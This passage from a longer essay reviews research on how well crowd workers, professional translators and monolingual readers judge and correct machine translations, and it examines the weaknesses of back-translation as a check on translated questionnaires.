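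*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) suggests why the crowd workers may have failed. The studies that supported using crowd workers tested them on output from older systems, so the findings may not carry over to better neural output. This fits the evidence that errors are harder to notice in fluent drafts.

It is also easy to find parity by accident. Careless raters add noise to the scores, which can hide a real difference just as a small sample can. Fischer and Läubli give an example from their own data, in which raters found omissions in five of 150 machine-translated segments and one of 150 human-translated ones, a fivefold difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.214).

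The system at issue in 2018 is long out of date, so we can learn little from the dispute about how good machine translation is now. The lesson about raters has held up better, partly because Freitag and colleagues tested it on a much larger scale.

### Professionals and crowd workers on the same scale

Freitag and colleagues took news translations from the 2020 WMT competition, 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. For each language pair they compared ten versions, two or three of them by people. Crowd workers and six professional translators scored the versions from 0 to 6, and another six professionals marked errors under MQM. All the raters could see the surrounding text. The table shows the human translations and a selection of the machine translations.

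| | Crowd (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Professionals (MQM, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | |
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine (Tohoku) | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine (Online-A) | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | |
| Human translation A | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
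| Human translation B | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| Best machine (VolcTrans) | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| Crowd's favourite (THUNLP) | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked a machine translation first in Chinese to English and one of the two human translations seventh. The crowd workers who produced WMT's original ratings had compared the Chinese-to-English output with another translation instead of the source. They had rated only one human translation and ranked it last of nine.

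The crowd also hardly distinguished good translations from bad ones. In German, their average ratings for the best and worst versions were 0.46 points apart, while the professionals' were 1.84 points apart. Both groups used the same scale, so the difference must come from the raters or how they worked. Each segment had three professional ratings and only one crowd rating, which makes the crowd's averages noisier, but more ratings of the same kind would not have widened the gap between those averages.

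This is good evidence that professional translators are better raters than a crowd, but weaker evidence that their ability to translate is the reason. Crowd workers may understand the source language less well, and they are often in more of a hurry. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers have to filter out false crowd ratings. Boredom doesn't affect automatic scores, and many of them agreed with the professionals' MQM ranking better than WMT's human ratings did.

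### Who rated the language models

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a human evaluation of 16 language pairs. For most pairs, raters marked minor and major errors and gave each segment a score from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, reached the top group in 14 pairs and equalled or beat the human translation in ten of them. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs for which there was a human translation.

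The paper describes its raters as professionals, but its list of their profiles is more varied. Grouping the results by type of rater, which Kocmi and colleagues do not do, gives this:

| Raters | Pairs with a human translation | Human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | 6 | 5 |
| Paid "expert crowd" of bilinguals | 6 | 1 |
| University linguists, researchers and students | 3 | 0 |

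Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference between the professionals and the other raters. This resembles the 2018 result, with language models in place of the early neural systems, but each type of rater judged different languages. The professionals' language pairs included Icelandic and Estonian, in which the models may have been weaker. The professionals who rated English-to-Chinese translations placed ten systems above the human translation. The pattern is therefore a reason to have professionals and lay bilinguals rate the same language pair, which the competition did not do.

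The closest comparison is a re-check of the Serbian results, which came from paid crowd workers. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation found that the raters had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. Some had marked every word of a segment because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, then given such segments scores ranging from 10 to 90. The researcher re-rated nine versions of 40 documents and concluded that the official scores might have underestimated the human translation and overestimated two of the machine systems. But Gemini still clearly beat the human translation.

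Kocmi and colleagues point out that professionals produce WMT's human translations, but without the rounds of editing that a published novel or a sworn translation gets. A system can therefore beat these translations without matching the best human work.

Literary texts received the highest scores of any type of text in the competition. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that marking errors may reward a translation that is technically correct but loses the author's voice. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human* (2026), readers judged long passages of fiction instead of checking them for errors, and they preferred the human translations. Lay people can therefore favour human translation too, when the task is to read and enjoy the text. This judgement may require no translation skill, since novels are written for readers.

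For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have raters compare several translations at once. It also encouraged the translators producing its human references to post-edit machine output, so future comparisons of "human" and machine translation may partly compare corrected and uncorrected machine translation. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model acting as the judge ranked post-edited translations far above human translations from scratch, with average ranks of 1.3 and 13.3. The paper suggests that the model may rank polished text higher, or may rank translations lower when they depart from the structure of the source. It concludes that only human ratings can distinguish between these explanations.

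### How much professionals disagree

Professionals judge a single passage much less reliably than a whole system. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to rate ten Japanese versions of English texts from the 2025 competition, nine by machines and one by a person. Two raters scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average, depending on how many versions they saw at once. The best and worst of the ten versions were only about 17 to 22 points apart on average. When the same person unknowingly scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by 8 to 14 points.

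The human translation came first in WMT's official English-to-Japanese ranking, but in this experiment it came fifth when raters saw one version at a time and third when they saw three at once. The experiment left out the literary texts, which may explain some of the change. Still, two groups of professionals judging much the same material disagreed on whether a language model had translated better than the human.

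Showing three versions at once reduced the gap between raters from 20 points to 17. The raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, even though a mistake in one version might have drawn their attention to the same passage in the others. Perhaps seeing the alternatives convinced them that some wordings they would otherwise have marked were acceptable.

The professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study also differed in severity. In Chinese to English, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 error points and the most lenient 3.50. In English to German, one rater often used the category for awkward style and another barely used it. These differences mostly cancel out when everyone rates all the systems. That is how the two groups of professionals could produce such similar rankings while agreeing only moderately on individual segments (a rank correlation of about 0.5).

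High agreement doesn't prove that raters are good either. In the 2025 competition, the correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, rated by three members of the paid crowd, and 0.28 for Japanese, rated by 40 people with professional backgrounds. Many systems had translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, which any Arabic speaker can see immediately. The Japanese translations were closer in quality, which makes raters more likely to disagree.

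Fischer and Läubli's own experiment tested the judgement of ten in-house translators at an insurance company, who received documents translated from German into English, French or Italian. Half the segments came from professional translators the company regularly hired and half from a neural system trained on insurance texts. The raters believed everything was machine translation. They had 90 minutes to flag wrong terms, omissions and typographical errors, and to correct spelling and grammar but not style.

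| | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 13% | 25% |
| German to French | 28% | 38% |
| German to Italian | 27% | 20% |
| All three | 24% | 28% |

The ten translators edited almost as many segments written by other professionals as segments produced by the machine. They flagged no type of error significantly more often in one group than in the other. One translator complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had actually written.

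This could mean that professional translations contain many errors, or that professionals change things that aren't wrong. The raters may have been stricter because they believed the text came from a machine, and mixing two translators' work in one document created some inconsistencies that neither had made. Nobody checked the edits, so the experiment doesn't show how many were necessary.

### Real errors or other preferences

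Professionals' stricter scores could therefore reflect real errors or mere preferences. *Large Language Models "Ad Referendum"* (2024), a study of legal translation, used three experienced translators as raters on the ground that experts may identify errors that students and other non-professionals miss. That is a sensible reason, but it assumes that the additional problems professionals find are real errors rather than preferences.

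The types of error that Freitag and colleagues' raters marked are some evidence that professionals don't object mainly to the style of machine translation. Accuracy errors made up 66% of the gap between human and machine translations in English to German and 72% in Chinese to English. Machine translations into German had over four times as many error points for mistranslation as human ones, but only twice as many for awkward style. However, the raters chose the labels themselves and may have marked some matters of preference as accuracy errors. Fischer and Läubli noticed their translators flagging a wrong pronoun as a "terminology" error.

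The more informative case in the German data is a human paraphrase, which linguists made by rewording an existing translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning. It was correct but unlike what most people would write. Professionals ranked it above every machine system, while the crowd ranked it below two of them. In WMT's original ratings, by researchers and translators, it came last of ten. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations that are easy to rate. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found the same tendency in crowd workers rating German-to-English translations. At least this preference among lay raters seems to come from being unable to verify the meaning, since someone who is unsure whether a free translation means the same as the source may well mark it down.

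Professionals probably do see more real errors of meaning, then, and mark some harmless wordings as well. To measure the two separately, researchers would have to plant errors in a translation, add an equal number of unusual but correct wordings, and count how often each rater marks either. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for this kind of problem, combines the two counts into a measure of how well a person tells errors from good passages:

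d′ = z(share of errors marked) − z(share of good wordings marked)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Suppose a professional marks 80% of the errors and 50% of the good wordings, while a lay bilingual marks 50% and 20%. The professional finds more errors, but d′ is 0.84 for both, so the professional is only more willing to mark a wording as wrong. If the professional marked 80% of the errors and 20% of the good wordings, d′ would be 1.68, and the professional would be better at checking.

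Stasimioti and Sosoni's experienced translators made more of the necessary edits than the novices did, but also twice as many edits that merely reflected a preference, so they may have been better at telling errors from good passages or only quicker to object. If professionals are only quicker to object, a company could get similar results from untrained bilinguals by telling them to mark anything doubtful. If professionals are better at recognizing errors, that instruction would mostly produce more false alarms.

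## Correcting a translation without reading the source text

Researchers can test how much a checker relies on the source text by removing it. The checker then has only the draft, a command of the target language and some knowledge of the subject. If people can still find and repair most errors, checking takes only some of a translator's skills, and companies could give the work to people who know only the target language.

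### Clues in the target text

*Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025) gives an example from a travel review about the Great Wall of China, machine-translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese. Portuguese has three words for "wall": *parede* for the wall of a room, *muro* for one around a property and *muralha* for the defensive wall of a city or fortress. The translation used all three for the Great Wall.

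A reader can correct this error without reading the English source. The review mentions watchtowers and soldiers shooting arrows, which rules out the wall of a room, and the right word already appears elsewhere in the draft. Reading the English would help little, because "wall" can mean any of the three.

Grammar and the purpose of the text provide other clues. In a review of Notre Dame, the draft had the masculine pronoun *ele* for the cathedral, which is feminine in Portuguese. In an eBay help page about buying without an account, "guest" became *hóspede*, which means a hotel guest.

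Now suppose that an English leaflet reads "Do not take these tablets with food" and the machine leaves out the "not":

- "Tome estes comprimidos com alimentos."

This is good Portuguese for "Take these tablets with food", an ordinary instruction for many medicines. A pharmacist who knows the drug might object, and so might a reader who finds advice elsewhere in the leaflet to take the tablets on an empty stomach, but anyone else has no reason to suspect an error. A checker who has the English only has to notice the word "not", though half of the professionals who worked without highlights in Sarti and colleagues' study missed a dropped negation even with the source text available.

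A reader without the source text can detect an error from context only if the wrong version fits the rest of the text, or what is known about the world, worse than the right one would. To correct the error, the reader also needs enough context to work out the right version.

### Early experiments

Koponen (2016), in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*, traces the idea of post-editing without the source text to the early years of machine translation, when Edmundson and Hayes assumed in 1958 that post-editors would work from the draft and a code giving each word's part of speech, case and number.

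Krings challenged the idea that companies could cut costs by having monolingual staff correct machine translations. *Repairing Texts* (Krings and Koby, 2001) describes how he had groups of translators post-edit with and without the source text. According to Koponen's summary of the book, those without the source corrected 79% of the errors, but the errors they left seriously changed the meaning. They corrected over 90% of the errors in word order and punctuation, but only 54% of those in which a word had become the wrong part of speech, such as a noun instead of a verb. They were slightly faster than translators who had the source, but Krings did not consider post-editing without it viable.

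In *Enabling Monolingual Translators* (Koehn, 2010), ten students at the University of Edinburgh corrected a statistical system's English translations of eight short news stories from Arabic and Chinese, neither of which they knew. For half of the stories, they had only the draft. For the other half, the software also offered alternative translations of each phrase and suggested how to continue a sentence. Judges compared each finished sentence with a professional translation and accepted it only if it was fluent and had the same meaning. They judged other professional translations of the same stories in the same way.

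| Sentences judged correct | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 61% | 66% |
| Students, draft only | 35% | 26% |
| Students, draft with alternatives | 34% | 30% |
| Best student | 50% | 50% |
| Weakest student | 23% | 12% |

The judges were strict. All three who saw a professional's headline, "Heavy Rains Plague Western India Leaving 43 Dead", rejected it, and Koehn found it hard to tell why. The scores are therefore better for comparing the two groups than for estimating how many sentences would mislead a reader. Koehn also doesn't report how many sentences in the raw drafts the judges would have accepted, so some of the students' correct sentences may already have been correct in the machine's draft.

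Three students got about half of the Arabic sentences right, as many as the weakest of the three professionals. Koehn concludes that someone who writes well and understands the subject may be as good as a professional translator. This conclusion seems generous, because the other two professionals scored 67%, and in Chinese the best student scored 15 percentage points below the weakest professional.

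Results also depended on the story. For one Arabic political story, students working from the draft alone got 45% of the sentences right and professionals 50%. For a story about a car explosion in Britain, students got 10% right and professionals 60%. Names were a particular problem. One Chinese draft turned a man called Johndroe into "Strong Zhuo", and a student changed this to "Qiang Zhuo". Students could see that the name was odd but had little to help them work out the right one.

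None of these students could have translated a sentence of Arabic, so their successful corrections are evidence against the strict claim that checking a translation requires the skill to produce one. But a reader would not have known which third of the sentences to trust.

### Volunteers from a support forum

ACCEPT, a European research project, studied users of online support forums for Norton software, who had a practical reason to correct machine translations. For *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content* (2013), Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien had four German speakers and four French speakers correct a statistical system's translations of English forum posts. Seven of the eight worked both with and without the source text. The researchers compared each corrected segment with the raw machine translation.

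| | German, no source | German, with source | French, no source | French, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fluent than the draft | 67% | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| Closer to the source in meaning | 43% | 56% | 67% | 64% |
| Further from the source in meaning | 28% | 20% | 15% | 11% |

For the German speakers, having the English text made little difference to fluency but a larger difference to meaning. The French speakers improved the meaning about as often without the English as with it, perhaps because most of them rated their own English as only middling. But the two conditions used different posts, and the researchers scored the results themselves without hiding which version was which.

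One forum user wrote "Thats what I was after", and the machine translation had a fragment meaning "This, what I after". A post-editor working without the source changed it to *So dachte ich zumindest*, "At least that's what I thought". On a scale from 0 to 4, the sentence's fluency rose from 1 to 4 and its fidelity to the source fell from 1 to 0. Readers could have told from the raw translation that something was missing, but not from the corrected version. Monolingual post-editing can therefore leave an error unrepaired and make it harder to find.

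The project's final experiment, which Germann, Mitchell and Roguet (2014), in *Data and report from user studies on monolingual post-editing*, describe, had 13 volunteers and hid the origin of each segment from the raters. Averaging the volunteers' scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, gives these results:

| | Raw draft | Corrected without the source | Corrected with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 3.09 | 3.16 | 3.59 |
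| French to English | 3.13 | 3.26 | 3.44 |

Scores again varied a lot among the four people who worked into English without seeing the French. Two scored slightly below the raw draft, while another scored 3.52, almost as high as the best of those who had the French.

Germann and colleagues report a more favourable result for monolingual post-editing, using texts about cholera relief and baby massage. Judges preferred the monolingual post-editors' version in 45 of 105 pairs and the bilingual post-editors' version in 29. But the monolingual group started from the drafts of an improved translation system, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the source text from the effect of a better draft. The researchers also assigned some French speakers to work without the source, and all of them switched to using it.

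### A subject expert with three drafts

The most favourable result comes from a study of one person. In *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage* (Schwartz, 2014), an English speaker who knew no French corrected the translation of a French research article in a field they knew well. The expert could combine drafts from three systems, and labelled each of the 241 segments to show whether a bilingual needed to look at it.

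The expert was confident about 209 segments (87%), and a bilingual judge rated 202 of these as fully correct. A company using this method would have had to send only the other 32 segments to a bilingual, and would have missed faults in seven segments. The labels partly solve the problem with the Edinburgh students' texts, because the next person can see which sentences to trust.

However, nobody rated the raw drafts, so many of the 202 segments may have been correct before the expert edited them. The article was also about machine translation of a literary work, and an expert in that field probably knows what mistakes such systems make. Having three drafts may have helped too, since a disagreement between them suggests that at least one is wrong.

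Some of the seven faults were trivial, such as a stray space in a web address. In a more serious one, the French describes techniques that produce translations of ever higher quality, but the expert's version was "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve," which is fluent and plausible but omits the clause about translation quality. In another, the phrase "profile of the player" appears in a questionnaire about a translated literary text. The French word *lecteur* can mean a reader or a device that plays recordings. Here the context exposed the error, but the expert still missed it.

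Schwartz also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which eight people corrected translations from Russian into English without seeing the source text. They got 71% of the sentences right when the text had originally been written in English and then translated into Russian, but only 57% when it had originally been written in Russian. Schwartz suggests that the texts first written in English may have kept their English word order in Russian, which makes them easier to recover. Tests that include such texts may therefore exaggerate what monolingual post-editors can do.

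### Errors people can and cannot repair

In *On the correctness of machine translation*, Koponen and Salmi (2015) looked at which errors people can repair from the target text. They gave 48 translation students in Finland machine translations of two English newspaper articles into Finnish, one set from a statistical system and the other from one based on hand-written rules. The students could edit a sentence, mark it as needing no correction, or mark it as unintelligible.

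Of the 1,036 sentences the students edited, 49.8% ended up with the right meaning. But the draft had already had the right meaning in 213 of those cases. Regrouping the published counts by the state of the draft, and including the sentences that students left unedited but labelled, gives a less encouraging picture:

| | Right meaning in the draft | Wrong meaning in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the student's version | 270 | 303 |
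| Wrong in the student's version | 60 | 469 |
| Marked as unintelligible | 21 | 310 |
| Total | 351 | 1,082 |

So the students repaired 28% of the sentences that were wrong and spoiled 17% of those that were right.

The easiest errors to repair were words in the wrong form. In a sentence about a spider that "turned out to be quite common", the Finnish adjective was plural, and 11 of 12 students got the sentence right. General knowledge also helped. When the draft said a scientist was trying to give new species "a proper noun" in Latin, 10 of 11 students worked out that it should be a proper name. The other system's draft of the same sentence contained 11 errors, and only 1 of 12 students recovered the meaning.

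Missing words and idioms were the hardest to correct. The rule-based system translated "a decade and a half" as "quite a decade". Some students deleted "quite a", but nobody guessed that the text meant 15 years. In another sentence, researchers had found that people don't make many more calls even when they "are given unlimited cheap or free calls". The draft had only "are called", and none of the 12 students changed it, because nothing about it looked wrong.

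Sometimes students noticed an error but could not repair it. In the source, a scientist doubted that climate change was responsible for Britain's new inhabitants, meaning insects. In the draft, he doubted that climate change was "accountable to Britain's inhabitants". Six of 12 students marked this as unintelligible, which would at least have warned the next reader. Another student wrote that the scientist doubted that Britain's inhabitants were responsible for climate change.

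### Good German with the wrong content

Everyone in the Finnish experiment worked without the source. *Monolingual post-editing* (Nitzke, 2016) offers a more direct comparison, because its 12 professional translators and 12 students worked both with and without it. Each participant translated two short English texts into German from scratch, post-edited Google's translations of two more with access to the English, and post-edited another two without it. The experiment took place in 2012, before Google adopted neural translation. Participants had no time limit and could use the internet. In the table, surface errors are those a reader can see without the source, and content errors are additions, omissions and wrong information.

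| Average per text | Surface errors | Content errors |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 1.47 | 0.61 |
| Post-editing with the source | 1.56 | 0.30 |
| Post-editing without the source | 1.30 | 2.23 |

Without the English source, the participants wrote German that was at least as clean as in the other two tasks, but they left or introduced about seven times as many content errors as when they post-edited with the source. That came to two content errors per text, which is a lot for texts of 100 to 148 words.

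One English text was about Sudan's government, which included a minister whom the International Criminal Court had charged with crimes against humanity. In one participant's version, the court had invited the government to a ministerial meeting on human rights violations. In another text, "full-time leaders" in hunter-gatherer societies became tourist guides, probably because the German word *Führer* can mean either "leader" or "guide".

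More experienced translators did not make noticeably fewer content errors, as one would expect if most of these errors came from missing information rather than a lack of skill. The professionals tended to be dissatisfied with the texts they had corrected without the source, so they may have suspected that something was wrong. Nitzke considers such texts unsuitable for publication but mostly good enough for readers who only need information.

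### The claim that 98% of errors are visible

Picinini and Castilho reached a much more optimistic conclusion with newer systems. Four professional translators who had long worked for eBay marked errors in translations produced by Microsoft and DeepL in February 2024. They first read the Portuguese alone, then marked the same texts again a week later with the English alongside.

The average results were similar in both rounds. In the larger set of texts, the translators marked an average of 43 errors in Microsoft's output in each round. For DeepL, the average was 15 in the first round and 13 in the second. Their ratings favoured DeepL both times. This is reasonable evidence that people can compare two systems without looking at the source. The translators also said the first round took much less time, though they were less confident in it.

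Picinini and Castilho then classified the errors and judged that a reader could have detected 325 of 333, or 98%, from the Portuguese alone. The number of errors each translator marked gives some reason to doubt this much stronger claim. The first number in each cell is from the round without the English, and the second is from the round with it.

| Translator | Microsoft, 41 sentences | Microsoft, 83 sentences | DeepL, same 83 sentences |
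|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23, 23 | 44, 41 | 9, 6 |
| 2 | 20, 26 | 29, 13 | 10, 5 |
| 3 | 6, 17 | 28, 36 | 10, 10 |
| 4 | 46, 48 | 71, 81 | 30, 32 |

Translator 3 marked only six errors in the first set without the English, and 17 with it. All such increases total 39, so at least 39 of the 338 errors marked in the second round were ones that the same person had not marked in the first. The translators had therefore found at most 88% of these errors without the source. Translator 2's count for Microsoft's longer set fell from 29 to 13, perhaps because the English showed that some suspicious passages were right. Increases and decreases like these can cancel out in an average.

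The fixed order of the rounds complicates the comparison. Translators find new errors on a second reading even without new information, which would make the English seem more useful than it was. But they could also carry over errors they had already found, which would make the rounds look more alike.

"Detectable" is also a judgement made with hindsight. Once somebody knows that *hóspede* (hotel guest) is the wrong word, it seems obvious that it doesn't belong on a shopping site. The percentage may also give extra weight to obvious errors. The 333 errors include 149 major ones, the same number that the four translators marked in total in the second round. If the figure comes from that total, each error was counted once for every translator who noticed it, so an error that all four noticed counted four times.

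Six of the eight errors that Picinini and Castilho considered undetectable were major. For example, an eBay help page explained that people can usually buy items under $5,000 without an account, but need one to bid in an auction. The translation left out the sentence about auctions. Someone reading only the Portuguese would find nothing wrong with the page, and could wrongly assume that they can bid without an account.

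The most important omission is errors that nobody marked in either round. Van Tellingen and colleagues' translators missed many planted errors even when they had the source text. If the eBay translators also missed errors, those were probably harder to see than the ones they marked, so 98% would overstate the share of errors a reader can detect.

### A hidden source text and an unreadable language

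Picinini and Castilho suggest that evaluating translations without the source text could widen the pool of evaluators, because it requires only one language. Their experiment hid the source from its four participants, but all of them were professional translators from English, so it can't show whether people who don't know the source language could do the work.

A translator who sees *hóspede* on a shopping site can work out that it came from the English word "guest". Someone who knows no English would also find the word odd, but would have to guess the right one from the rest of the page. Similarly, someone who knows Dutch might trace "the PS cup" in the Antwerp students' draft back to *kopstuk* without seeing the article. The eBay translators may also have known some of the help pages already.

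Knowing the source language also gives people other ways to check a translation. Some of Nitzke's participants translated the German draft back into English with Google Translate, then looked up possible English words in a dictionary. This helps only if the checker can read English.

Krings, Koponen and Salmi, Nitzke, and Picinini and Castilho all hid the source text from translators or translation students. Koehn's students and Schwartz's expert could not read the source language, and the forum users knew varying amounts of English. These experiments can't confirm that people who can't read the source language do worse, because Schwartz's expert produced some of the best results and the languages, systems and scoring methods all differed. A fair test would give the same drafts, without the source text, to people who know the source language and people who don't, and match the two groups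 for knowledge of the subject and the target language.

Better translation systems may help monolingual checkers less than hoped. A language model that translates the whole review at once can use the same context that a reader uses to replace *parede* with *muralha*, so newer systems should make fewer mistakes of this kind. A larger share of the remaining errors may then be ones that context doesn't reveal, such as the missing "European" in GPT-5's idiomatic French draft.

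## Back-translation as a check by people who cannot read the translation

A hospital manager who reads no Portuguese can't see that the Portuguese translation of a leaflet has lost the "not" from "Do not take these tablets with food". But the manager can ask a person or a program to translate the Portuguese back into English. If it comes back as "Take these tablets with food", at least one of the two translations is wrong.

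Tyupa (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*, lists psychology, marketing, educational testing and nursing among the fields that use back-translation to check translations. Anyone with a free translation program can do the same. Back-translation is therefore a good test of the aided claim, that a checker with the right aid needs none of a translator's skills.

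### How the check works

1. A translator or a program translates the source text, here in English, into the target language.
2. A second translator, or a program working in the other direction, translates the result back into English without using the original.
3. The user compares the two English texts.
4. If they differ in meaning, the user asks the translator about the passage, or rewords the English and tries again. If they match, the user accepts the translation.

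Someone who cannot read a translation can judge it soundly from a back-translation only if the back-translation reproduces every error in the translation and adds none of its own. Often it does neither, so there are four possible outcomes. The German example in the table is from a survey questionnaire and appears in Behr and Hanke's *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (2019). The other examples are from Somers's *Round-Trip Translation* (2005), which uses the output of free web programs to illustrate the problem.

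| | Original | Translation | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions right | The spirit is willing but the flesh is weak | *Дух желает, но плоть слаба* | The spirit wishes, but the flesh is weak |
| Error exposed | campaigning (by charities) | *Wahlkampf* | election campaigning |
| Error hidden | tit for tat | *melharuco para o tat* | tit for tat |
| False alarm | Select this link to look at our home page | *Selezioni questo collegamento per guardare il nostro Home Page* | Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page |

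The Portuguese translation of "tit for tat" is meaningless, but it translates back to the original English because the program replaced "tit" with the name of a bird, left "tat" unchanged, and then reversed both steps. The Italian translation is quite acceptable apart from a possible gender mistake, but the program mistranslated *selezioni* when translating it back into English. The word is a polite way of telling someone to select something, but it is also the plural noun "selections", and the program translated it back as the noun.

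Comparing the two English texts also takes judgement. An English speaker reading a back-translation of Yamada's Japanese text might notice that Gil Amelio had "moved to" NeXT Computer instead of turning to it, but might dismiss this as harmless rewording, like "wishes" for "is willing". Somers points out that even two human translators would not reproduce the original word for word.

People who compare an original with its back-translation don't always agree on the flaws. In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr (2017) had additional people compare originals and back-translations from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. They and the survey's official checkers did not consistently detect the same ones.

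Back-translation into English can't reveal some errors. The Spanish draft about the traveler ticket used the informal "you" when the client wanted the formal one. English uses "you" for both, so the client couldn't have seen the mistake even in a perfect back-translation.

### How much a match or a mismatch tells the user

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a program translates 1,000 sentences and gets 50 wrong. Back-translation exposes 35 of the wrong sentences but also raises a false alarm for 95 of the 950 right ones.

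Of the 50 wrong sentences, the user flags 35 and misses 15. Of the 950 right ones, the user flags 95. The chance that a flagged sentence is wrong is therefore:

35 / (35 + 95) ≈ 27%

and the chance that an unflagged sentence is wrong is:

15 / (15 + 855) ≈ 1.7%

So nearly three in four flagged sentences are translated correctly, but a sentence that passes is about a third as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one. The check could be quite useful to someone who can drop or reword the 130 flagged sentences, but it is less useful to someone who has to send all 1,000 and can't tell which of the 130 need changing.

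The result gets worse if the same system translates in both directions and makes the same mistakes in each. If it wrongly treats an English word and a Portuguese word as equivalent, it may replace the first with the second and then change it back, hiding the error. The last column assumes that this reduces the share of errors exposed from 70% to 30%. It also assumes a false alarm rate of 4% instead of 10%, because a consistent system may raise fewer false alarms.

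| | Independent back-translation | Same system | Same system, fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences flagged, out of 50 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Right sentences flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 95 | 38 |
| Chance that a flagged sentence is wrong | 27% | 14% | 28% |
| Chance that an unflagged sentence is wrong | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.7% |

The last column is the most misleading for the user, who sees 53 differences instead of 130 and may conclude that the translation is better. The translation contains the same 50 errors, and 35 of them are in sentences that seem to have passed the check.

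Better translation also makes the alarms less informative. If 1% of the sentences were wrong, and the independent back-translation still exposed errors and raised false alarms at the original rates, about 7% of the flagged sentences would be wrong. A user who checked a few dozen alarms and found almost no errors might reasonably start to ignore them.

### Brislin's method and how researchers adopted it

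The psychologist Richard Brislin popularized back-translation with a 1970 article. Coulthard (2013) describes the article in detail in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, a doctoral thesis highly critical of the method. Brislin worked on Guam with students who were not professional translators. They spoke English and either Korean or one of eight Micronesian languages.

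In Brislin's procedure, one bilingual translates the text and another translates it back "blindly", without having read the original. He wrote only that two identical English versions "suggest" that the translation is equivalent, and gave three reasons why they might not:

- Both translators may follow the same rule for words that aren't really equivalent, such as *amigo* and "friend".
- The back-translator may manage to make sense of a poor translation.
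- The translation may keep the grammar of the original, which makes it easy to translate back but useless for questioning people who know only the target language.

All three produce hidden errors. In *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, Dept remarks that people who cite Brislin often forget that he described the shortcomings of back-translation. Dept co-founded cApStAn, a company that sells other ways of checking translated surveys.

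Brislin recommended other safeguards alongside back-translation. He advised researchers to start with simple English, without metaphors or the passive voice, and to change the English if it proved hard to translate. He cited a survey in Laos in which Fink found nobody competent to translate from English into Lao. Fink had the questions translated into Lao by way of Thai and back again by the same route, and revised the English when some of them came back with a different meaning. Brislin also wanted researchers to try out the finished questionnaire, for instance by asking some respondents to explain their answers. A bizarre explanation would suggest that the translation had not conveyed the question.

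Later guidelines kept several of these steps. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993) recommends back-translation, review by a committee and a trial of the questionnaire. Researchers sometimes do less. The review *Instrument translation process* covers 47 studies that translated research questionnaires, of which 38 used back-translation, and 13 of those did no further testing. Ozolins, Hale and colleagues complain in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research* that health researchers often adopt the method uncritically and fail to document how they used it.

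*Psychometric Assessment of the Handwriting Proficiency Screening Questionnaire (HPSQ)* describes a typical but more careful use of back-translation, for the Thai version of a questionnaire about children's handwriting. Two Thai speakers with clinical backgrounds each translated the questions, and the lead researcher helped them agree on one version. Two native English speakers living in Thailand then translated it back. They had no medical training, and the researchers did not tell them what the questions were meant to measure. This helped because a back-translator who knows what a question should ask can more easily correct a mistranslation without noticing. Finally, an expert committee examined all the versions.

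### What back-translation misses in questionnaires

Behr also had native speakers check the survey translations directly. Back-translation uncovered some problems, but it raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

One hidden problem was in the statement "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German translation used *depressiv*, which suggests an illness more strongly than *deprimiert*, the usual word for feeling low. English uses "depressed" for both, so the back-translation, "I've felt low and depressed", looked fine. In one of the false alarms, "a club, society or an association" was back-translated as "an association, a collective or a federation". This might worry a researcher, but the three words had changed only in the translation back into English.

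The main alternative is team translation. Behr and Hanke describe a version developed for the European Social Survey. Two people translate the questions independently, a team compares their versions and settles on a final wording, and the researchers then test the questionnaire and document their decisions. The team discusses the translated text itself, so it can deal with awkward or misleading phrases that a back-translation can't show. But every member has to know the target language well.

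Behr and Braun (2023), in *How does back translation fare against team translation?*, compared the two methods using German translations of English survey questions. They identified 29 problems in the initial translations. None of these remained after team translation, while 22 remained after back-translation and correction.

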